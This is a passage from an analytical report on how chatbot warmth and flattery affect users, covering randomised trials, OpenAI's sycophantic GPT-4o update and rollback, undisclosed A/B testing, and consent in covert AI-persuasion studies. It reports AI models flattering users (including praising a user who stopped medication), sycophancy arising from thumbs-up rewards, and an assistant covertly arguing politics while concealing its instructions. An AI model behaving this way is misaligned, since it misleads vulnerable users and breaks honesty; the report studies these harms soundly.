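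None of this had a detectable effect on average health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding arms differed in emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and in social health by 0.04. This is good evidence against a large average effect, but it does not rule out serious harm to a minority. If 5% of participants got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations.

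The topic mattered slightly more than the tone. People who talked about their feelings and personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated politics. The politics group had better emotional health than people who had only one session, while the emotional group had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed the benefit of doing something else. This explanation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people between the one-session and four-week trials.

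To see whether some individuals fared worse than average, the team estimated how each participant's liking and sadness at parting changed over time. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the team treats as a signal of dependency. The table shows how much more common this pattern was in some groups than in others. The shares are approximations calculated from the published odds ratios.

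| Groups compared | Share with the pattern | Number needed to harm | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding | 25% and 21% | 23 | 0.025 |
| Emotional and political conversations | 25% and 21% | 23 | 0.015 |
| Relationship-seeking with emotional conversations, and relationship-avoiding with political ones | 27% and 18% | 11 | 0.002 |

The figure of 11 is probably more relevant to companion apps, whose users typically get a warm chatbot and talk to it about their lives. But "harm" is a strong word here, because a participant counts as harmed if liking falls and sadness rises by any amount. Sadness in the final week leads some participants in every arm to meet that definition. The evidence for the first row is also borderline, since an ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05.

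The coldest version may also have had drawbacks. Of the participants who chose to say goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions. About 44% of all participants said goodbye, so the 15.8% is probably about 25 people. The question was also about their feelings towards the AI, so their answers may reflect annoyance more than distress. Still, an ethics review board should count a cold chatbot among a trial's risks rather than treat it as a placebo, because a lonely person assigned to it will spend a month confiding in something that responds coldly.

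### Flattery and conflicts with other people

In a live experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people discussed their own conflicts with an AI. Those who got approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got condemnation, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In another experiment, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it and read a single reply from an AI. The differences were 2.04 and 1.45 points. In both experiments, people trusted the approving AI more and were keener to use it again. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 includes a third experiment, which brings the total to 2,405 people.

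It is less clear that the approving chatbot misled people in the live experiment. In the reading experiment, Reddit users had already judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong, so the flattering reply pushed readers away from that judgement. In the live experiment, participants discussed their own conflicts, which nobody else had judged. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the condemning chatbot talked them into guilt they did not deserve.

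*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one rather than a condemning one. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives, and a second step removed any validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The outcomes were not quite the same as those in the *Science* experiments, but the result suggests that some of the difference those experiments found between approval and condemnation came from the condemnation.

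Repeated flattery did affect how satisfied people were with their social lives. The same researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics where approval could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend measurably less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

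The researchers think that friends became less satisfying because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as other people did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign how well understood people felt, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory outcome.

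None of these experiments found that flattery affected one group more than others. The 2025 preprint of the *Science* experiments reports that personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made no detectable difference, and concludes that anyone can be susceptible. In the three-week trial, flattery did not affect people with weak social networks more than others on any of the main outcomes. These results count against the idea that flattery is a problem only for vulnerable people, but they are much weaker evidence that vulnerable people react like everybody else.

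The live experiment shows why. Its estimate of how much approval made people feel in the right had a standard error of about 0.115 points. If a fifth of the participants were vulnerable, the standard error of the difference between the effect on them and the effect on everyone else would be 2.5 times as large, or 0.29 points. The experiment would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points, which would mean that approval moved vulnerable people by about 1.7 points and everyone else by 0.9. A smaller difference could well have gone unnoticed. The questionnaires also left out depression and unusual beliefs, though they covered personality and AI use.

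### Following a chatbot's advice

Flattery and warmth matter more if people act on what a chatbot tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Eight groups each used a different version of the chatbot, covering every combination of three features switched on or off: a prompt that emphasised safety, a prompt that asked for concrete advice, and access to personal information about the user. A ninth group talked about their hobbies instead.

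Each participant had one 20-minute conversation. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said so. Access to personal information raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers. But if they are roughly right, a version that gives worse advice will affect what many of its users do.

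The safety prompt made the chatbot give less advice, but it did not detectably reduce the rate of harmful advice. The trial could hardly have shown an improvement, because only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. At follow-up, people given personalised advice were slightly better off than people given advice that didn't use personal information, but no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. Kirk and colleagues found that giving their chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on health. The two trials used different kinds of personal information, and both estimates are close to zero.

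### What only random assignment could show

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals whose depression or anxiety had become clearly worse by the follow-up. They found that about 6% to 8% of each group had worsened, including more than a hundred people who had taken personal advice from an AI. The advice probably accounts for few of these cases, if any, because moods rise and fall over two or three weeks and the people who talked about hobbies deteriorated at much the same rate. Without that comparison group, an accurate news report of these cases could have led readers to blame the advice.

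That conclusion has limits. If a ninth of the participants were in the hobby group, the difference in deterioration rates has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a number needed to harm of around 30. It also had no group that never talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether the hobby conversations were harmless.

People choose different chatbots, and random assignment can also separate a chatbot's effect from their reasons for choosing it. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

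Someone who already thinks that chatbots have feelings may well prefer a warm one, so a survey showing that users of warm chatbots hold this belief would be weak evidence that the chatbots caused it. Kirk and colleagues instead assigned each participant a version. After a month, those with relationship-seeking versions gave answers 4.9 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, to questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. A single session had no detectable effect. For most people, a difference of 4.9 points is a small change of opinion. It could matter much more to someone who is starting to believe that a chatbot is sending her messages from her dead brother, but none of these trials tested that.

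### People in crisis

If OpenAI's weekly percentages applied to Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, about three of its roughly 2,000 participants would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, spread across five versions of the chatbot. The true number may well have been lower, since someone in crisis is unlikely to sign up for a month of daily tasks and pass the attention checks. Kirk and colleagues say that they studied the general population, and that reports of mental health crises suggest ways vulnerable users could be harmed.

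Participants also didn't use the chatbot much. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Results from such light use can't simply be scaled up to predict what will happen to someone who talks to a chatbot through the night, sleeps less and stops seeing friends.

Researchers also deliberately excluded the most dangerous situations. In the live flattery experiment, they asked about relatively minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single structured conversation with members of the general public partly for ethical and safety reasons, and they used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. These decisions were sensible, but they mean that their trial measured how people respond to a chatbot whose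 worst advice has been removed.

People with serious symptoms can take part in chatbot trials. Everyone in the Therabot trial had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. According to Tappin, the symptoms of those who used Therabot improved over four weeks compared with those of people on the waiting list. But experts had tuned Therabot to treat such people, so its success doesn't show how a flattering general-purpose chatbot would affect the same patients.

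## Is it wrong for a company to test chatbot versions on users who have not been told?

Companies can reach the people these trials miss, because those people already use their chatbots. But companies don't ask users before including them in an A/B test. The best-documented example is the test OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

### How the flattering version won

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company then gave these candidates to some of its users. The version that did best on user preference and daily visits was known internally as HH.

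The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. They found that it was too eager to keep conversations going and that it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes vaguer warnings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The discrepancy affects how much blame the company deserves, since it is worse to overrule testers who have named a danger than those who only have a bad feeling.

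On either account, some of OpenAI's own experts disliked an update that had good test results, and the company had to decide whether to withhold it for that reason. It released the update, HH, because the users who had tried it liked it. A week later it described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

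The earlier version, called GG, was not a safe baseline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. If the company compared HH with the version then in use, users in both arms of the test got a flattering chatbot.

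### What the test could not show

OpenAI says its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies side by side, and patterns of use. All of these improve when people enjoy flattery. The ratings were also not an independent check on the update, because OpenAI had trained it with an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

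Serious harm to a few users could even have made the results look better. Suppose, using OpenAI's weekly figure, that 0.07% of the users in a test are becoming psychotic or manic, and that flattery brings all of them back every day instead of half. The average return rate would then rise by 0.035 percentage points, which is too small a change for anyone to notice but still counts in favour of the version that is harming them.

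Finding the harm would have required looking for signs of distress in users' conversations, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI was not yet doing. OpenAI also did not test updates for sycophancy before release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Flattering users was against OpenAI's own Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback.

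Company tests also tend to be short. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that many medical trials need much longer follow-up than technology companies' A/B tests allow. A short test could miss the pattern Kirk and colleagues found, in which a friendly chatbot's appeal can fade over a month while attachment to it grows. In its first statement on the update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

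Some people stayed attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. The model may have helped many of these people.

### Do repeated tests favour flattery?

Even if one bad release is an accident, A/B testing may reward whatever keeps people using a product, without anyone intending it to. Engineers propose a change, the company tries it on some users, and the company keeps it only if retention, the share of users who keep coming back, holds up or improves. After many rounds, the changes it has kept will tend to be ones that raise retention. A chatbot can keep users by giving better answers, but also by agreeing with their mistakes, ending every reply with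 another question, hiding that it doesn't know something, or encouraging them to treat it as a friend. Engineers may well find these other behaviours easier to produce than better answers.

Suppose the candidates for an update vary independently in helpfulness and flattery, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in either raises retention by the same amount. A company that picks the best of five candidates on retention alone can expect helpfulness and flattery each to rise by about 0.8 standard deviations. The size of these increases depends on how much the candidates differ. If they all flatter users to nearly the same degree, flattery will barely rise.

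So far this kind of selection has probably been weak. A test with a yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information about the proposed change, and choosing among five candidates gives at most 2.3 bits. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, whereas training can adjust a model in response to ratings of a vast number of replies. The thumbs-up data therefore probably did more than A/B tests to make GPT-4o flattering. But a test can still do harm at the last step by favouring the most flattering of several trained models, as seems to have happened with HH.

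Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". It also reports that relying on users' feedback had greatly increased daily use, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of doing so. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026.

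### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The argument about undisclosed tests predates chatbots. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows users their friends' posts. Kramer, a Facebook researcher, and Guillory and Hancock, academics from Cornell University, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

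Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each targeted post had a chance of being hidden, between 10% and 90% depending on the user. Facebook also hid a similar number of posts at random from two control groups. A program then counted the positive and negative words in the participants' own posts.

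Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.1 points is only about one fewer positive word for every five people. The experiment can't show whether anyone felt much worse, because word counts are a crude measure of mood and a small average change could hide a few people who reacted badly. Facebook chose participants at random from people who used the site in English, and some of them must have been depressed.

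Facebook had not told any of the users about the experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its programme, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

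Ferrara and Yang (2015) raised similar ethical concerns in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* and studied contagion by observing Twitter users for a week without changing what they saw. This method avoids the ethical problem but provides weaker evidence, since friends may share a mood because they have all heard the same bad news.

Facebook's defenders replied that the News Feed never showed people everything their friends posted, because an algorithm always chose the posts. Facebook could have changed the algorithm to hide more of the positive posts from everybody, permanently, and few people would have known enough to complain. It seems odd to condemn the company for doing this to some users for a week to find out what would happen.

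### Are objections to A/B tests inconsistent?

Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics at the American health system Geisinger, has argued that such reactions follow a general pattern. People accept an organisation imposing either of two untested policies on everyone, but object when it compares the two in an experiment. Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 people, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019).

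In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. One group read that the director prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, and another read that the director puts up posters in every treatment room. A third group read that the director randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Participants rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 to 5. The badge scored 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

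The researchers found smaller gaps in six of seven further scenarios, which ranged from genetic testing to teachers' well-being, and no gap for policies on basic income. Health professionals objected about as much as laypeople. In another scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic get one of two approved drugs depending on which doctor is free, so chance decides their treatment with or without an experiment. People still liked the experiment less, but the gap was about 30% smaller than in a similar scenario without the walk-in clinic, and smaller again in a second sample.

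In four of the studies, the team also analysed participants' written comments. Of those who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that patients had not agreed to it or had not been told. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy made that complaint, even though patients had not agreed to the policies either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat a dessert with dairy and a different 30% can't eat one with peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30% of people, but an experiment that hands them out at random is a problem for 60%. An experiment can therefore get a lower average rating than either of the policies it tests, even if nobody dislikes experiments. They re-analysed seven of the scenarios, comparing ratings of the experiment with an estimate of how each person would have rated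 the policy they liked less. The gap disappeared, with average ratings of 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less-liked policy.

They had to estimate this because each participant in the original studies had rated only one option. Heck, Chabris and colleagues therefore asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020).

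| Scenario | Rating of each person's less-liked policy | Rating of the experiment | Objected to the experiment but to neither policy | Ranked the experiment best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% | 37% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% | 59% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% | 23% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% | 34% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% | 42% |

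In every scenario except self-driving cars, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. The dessert explanation can't account for that. But many people liked experiments, and a majority thought an experiment was the best way to choose between the drugs.

Another team repeated one of the original studies, ran six altered versions, and concluded that experiment aversion does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct repetition reproduced the original finding, and that the altered versions changed so many details at once that nobody can tell why their results differed. The studies suggest that a sizeable minority object to some experiments while accepting both of the things compared, and that the size of this minority depends heavily on the scenario and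 how researchers describe it.

We can infer little about chatbots from this research, because none of the scenarios involved one and the researchers deliberately chose policies that people found acceptable. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that real experiments caused controversy because they included something objectionable in itself. For example, the dating site OkCupid lied to some customers about how well they matched a potential date, and people who objected were objecting to the lie, not misunderstanding experiments.

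### Testing the argument on chatbots

Applied to a chatbot company, the charge of inconsistency rests on four premises:

1. The company may give version A to all its users without asking them.
2. It may give version B to all its users without asking them.
3. In an A/B test each user gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company could not have given them anyway.
4. Letting chance decide who gets which version wrongs nobody.

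All four are true of many tests, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with running those tests without asking. Suppose a company wants to know whether people understand medical answers better as bullet points or as paragraphs. Either format would be fine for everyone, nobody knows which is better (which research ethicists call equipoise), and the company measures how well people understand. Asking millions of users for permission would not protect any of them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* also describes the risk of A/B tests as usually minimal, but advises researchers to take the lack of consent more seriously when the topic is sensitive or the test might be deceptive or manipulative.

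A critic can also accept the charge of inconsistency and conclude that companies should not impose untested versions on everyone without asking either. Meyer and colleagues grant that it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. For a chatbot, that might mean announcing each change of personality and letting people keep the old one.

Testing HH differed from testing bullet points because OpenAI's own Model Spec ruled out flattery. If a version is too flattering to give to everyone, giving it to a random 1% of users is wrong for the same reason, though it wrongs fewer people. How wrong the test was depends on what OpenAI knew. If the Model Behavior team raised its concerns before the A/B test, OpenAI exposed users to a version that its own staff distrusted. If the team raised them only afterwards, the test may have been innocent, and OpenAI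 was at fault for the release. Neither OpenAI's account nor the *New York Times* report makes the order clear.

A chatbot version may also be acceptable for most people but dangerous for a few, as a more flattering one may be. A company that knows this can't defend a test by saying that it could have released the version to everyone, because releasing it without protecting those few would be wrong.

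Even when both versions are fit for release, the four premises leave out the purpose of the test. Meyer's hospital director wants to know which reminder saves more patients. If the director instead recorded which reminder led patients to book more appointments, the experiment would lose most of its justification, although every patient would get the same care. Meyer and colleagues defend an experiment in which the education company Pearson gave students at different schools versions of its software with or without encouraging messages. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, and Pearson could use that finding to help students learn. But a company that finds out which chatbot people have most trouble putting down can use the result to make its chatbots harder to stop using.

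OpenAI argues that return visits show that users find ChatGPT useful. That is probably right for most users, but it may be wrong for potentially vulnerable ones.

It is also harder for outsiders to find out what is going on in a test than in a release. When HH reached everyone, users compared their experiences and complained in public, and OpenAI rolled it back within days. A man in an A/B test whose chatbot starts calling him a genius can't do the same, because his friends' chatbots behave normally and he doesn't know he is in a test.

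### Would people be safer without tests?

Defenders of testing can reply that a company that stopped running A/B tests would still update its chatbot, and every harmful update would then reach all users at once. If a company with N users tests a harmful update on a share q of them, and has a probability d of detecting the harm and stopping, the expected number of people exposed is N[q + (1 − d)(1 − q)]. Without the test, all N would be exposed, so the test spares d(1 − q)N people on average.

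OpenAI has said only that its test included a small number of users. If it was 1% of 500 million, 5 million people took part. By OpenAI's 0.07% estimate, about 3,500 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, compared with 350,000 among all users. A test with an even chance of stopping a harmful release would, on average, spare about 173,000 of those 350,000 people from exposure to it. That is a strong reason to test, and it gets stronger as the number of users grows.

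But the benefit depends entirely on d. If a company measures only ratings and return visits, d is close to zero for harms like these, and the test spares almost nobody. The test may even do harm. The formula assumes that the company would release the version without a test, but OpenAI says it launched HH because of the positive signals from people who had tried it. Without those signals, it might have listened to the testers who thought something was off, so the A/B test may have exposed everyone to a version they would otherwise never have used.

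Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a talk on the same research, goes further. She argues that organisations with captive audiences, such as businesses, schools and health systems, often have an ethical obligation to experiment to learn the effects of what they do. Chatbot users are less captive than patients or pupils, but the principle still implies that OpenAI was wrong both to release HH and to go back to GG, which it knew to be sycophantic, without finding out how GG affected people.

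The same principle would support a test that OpenAI does not appear to have run in 2025. The company could have given a random group of users a less flattering version, left everyone else with GG, and compared how often signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning appeared in the two groups' conversations. No user would have been given a more flattering chatbot than they already had, and the results would have been about harm. The main moral objection is that the test would have delayed a possibly safer version for most users. If OpenAI was already confident that the less flattering version was safer, it should have given it to everyone straight away.

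After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. For some updates, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try new versions early and give feedback. These users would at least know they were part of a test. Many would probably be enthusiasts, though, and someone who is beginning to believe that a chatbot has chosen him as a divine messenger may sign up because of that belief.

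## What can participants consent to, and when does a study need to hide something?

People who volunteer to try an early version of a chatbot know that they are in a test, but that alone is not informed consent. Ethicists usually require that researchers give participants the information that matters to the decision, and that participants understand it, have the capacity to weigh it, and are free to refuse.

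All four are harder to secure when a study varies a chatbot's manner. The lonely woman from the start of the report, who gets a warm chatbot, may react differently to its warmth if the researchers tell her they are testing it. After three weeks she may believe that the chatbot cares about her, whatever she read on the consent form. If she becomes manic, she may be unable to reconsider. And if she comes to depend on the chatbot, she can't quit the study without giving the chatbot up.

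### Does a warning spoil the result?

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people know that a chatbot may flatter them. They recruited 2,800 people online and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own life, and the chatbot treated whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, while the other three saw a banner above the chat. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and the third also included a warning that such validation had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

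People who saw either of the two warnings about flattery trusted the chatbot less than people who saw no label, considered it less objective and were less keen to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they felt just as understood and cared for, and they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and about as willing to apologise or make amends. The plain statement that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect.

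This weakens the argument that researchers must keep quiet about flattery to get a valid result. They can apparently warn participants and still get much the same answer about how flattery affects people's judgement of their own conflicts. The warning would have more effect on the results of a trial that measured trust or the wish to come back.

The confidence interval is wide enough that the strongest label could have reduced people's sense of being right by 0.2 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, that is a third of the gap between an approving and a condemning chatbot in the earlier live experiment on flattery. Each conversation lasted only eight turns, so a warning might have a larger or smaller effect over a month. Because every participant got the flattering chatbot, the experiment can't show how much flattery harms people who know about it.

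The same finding is discouraging for participants, because a warning lets them decline but may not help them resist the flattery once they have accepted. An ethics review board therefore shouldn't assume that a frank consent form makes a risky version less risky.

Researchers can also tell people about the versions without telling them which one they have. The table compares four levels of disclosure in a trial of flattery.

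| What researchers tell participants | What participants can decide | What the trial measures |
|---|---|---|
| Which version each of them has | Whether to use that version | The combined effect of the version and the label |
| That some chatbots flatter and others don't, but not who has which | Whether to accept a chance of either | The effect of flattery on forewarned people |
| That the chatbot's manner varies, with details to follow at the end | Whether to trust the researchers with the details | The effect on people who know that something varies |
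| Nothing | Nothing | The effect on ordinary users |

In the second row, everyone is told the same thing, so random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the arms, which makes this a sensible default. Its main scientific drawback is that it affects who joins. Suppose that 20% of the people invited are vulnerable, and that half of them decline after reading about the risks while everyone else accepts. Vulnerable people would then make up 11% of participants, and the trial would need about 60% more people to detect the same subgroup effect. This is a reason to recruit more widely rather than to say less, because people who would refuse if they knew the risks are the people consent should protect.

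### Hiding the question but not the risk

*The Belmont Report* lets researchers withhold information only if the research truly requires it, any hidden risks are minimal (roughly, no greater than those of everyday life), and there is an adequate plan to tell participants afterwards what the researchers did and why (debriefing). Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully and may never hide a risk to get people to cooperate.

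These conditions allow researchers to hide what they expect to find. They could tell participants that the chatbot's manner varies, and that some people may end up lonelier or find it hard to stop using it, without revealing which manner they suspect of causing this. The conditions rule out advertising a harmless-sounding "study of everyday conversation" and then giving lonely people the version expected to make them lonelier.

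The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) involved modest concealment. Everyone agreed to take part, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers also did not ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. A participant who knows she is in an experiment and might be talking to a machine has most of the information she needs to decide whether to take part.

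Researchers can also ask participants to consent to being deceived. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories. They warned everyone beforehand that the information in the study might not be accurate, and did not hide that the arguments came from an AI. Warning participants respects them more than saying nothing, but they consent only to the kind of deception they were told about. Someone who agrees to read false claims about a conspiracy has not agreed to spend a month with a chatbot that may deepen a depression.

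### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The hardest case is research on influence that people don't notice, because fully describing the study to participants would make them notice it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the assistant and trust it, the team randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks. In one group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

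When participants consented at the start, the researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, how to get started, and that they might be exposed to persuasive information. They could not have known from this that the assistant that planned their trips would also argue with them about politics. Two university review boards classed the study as exempt, and Velez and colleagues describe no debriefing.

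The covert version moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, moved it by 0.36. On one policy question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Four in ten people in the covert arm never encountered the argument because the subject didn't come up.

The result is a good argument for some concealment. Most research on AI persuasion puts people into a conversation about politics and measures how far their views move. Velez and colleagues found that this approach probably overstates the danger in ordinary use, where such conversations are rare. This would have been hard to find if participants had known which subject to watch for. The harm to each participant was probably tiny, so the study comes close to meeting the Belmont conditions, apart from the missing debriefing.

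The requirement to answer direct questions truthfully is more awkward. In simulated conversations, the assistant's main model kept its instructions secret when asked about them. A participant who suspected something would naturally ask the assistant rather than email a professor. People in the covert arm were slightly more likely than others to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The researchers were using the assistant as their instrument, so they were arguably responsible for its evasions. They could have had it reply that it couldn't discuss how they had set it up, which would have kept the instructions secret without denying that they existed.

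A pilot on the same platform raises more concern about vulnerable people. For nine days in July 2026, the team randomly assigned 4,423 participants to an assistant that either gave a balanced account of social media's effects on mental health or argued for the benefits without volunteering the harms. The team instructed the assistant to drop the argument if a user showed distress. This sensible precaution could not protect a depressed user who never mentioned her mood and decided, on the assistant's advice, that scrolling was good for her. A general warning about persuasive information gives her little reason to doubt what the assistant tells her about her health.

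### Can debriefing undo an effect?

In the pilot, the pro-social-media prompt moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations while in use. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had used that version were also less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful, an effect that lasted about eight weeks, longer than most. An immediate correction might have shortened this effect, but it would also have revealed, a week before the main experiment, that the assistant sometimes covertly argued for one side. Researchers who plan several covert studies on the same people have a continuing reason to delay telling them about the deception.

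In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale straight after the conversation, and were 6.8 at the follow-up.

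This evidence of a lasting effect is weaker than it looks. The chatbot argued high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift the same way when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts that people had also rated above 5 but had not discussed. Those ratings had barely moved immediately after the conversations, so the chatbot did have an effect. But by the follow-up they had fallen too, and the gap between discussed and undiscussed acts had narrowed, so some of the apparent persistence is probably drift.

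Teng and colleagues kept the chatbot's aim secret and describe no debriefing, so we can't tell from their study whether debriefing would have worked. The study does show the effects participants may be left with if researchers don't debrief them.

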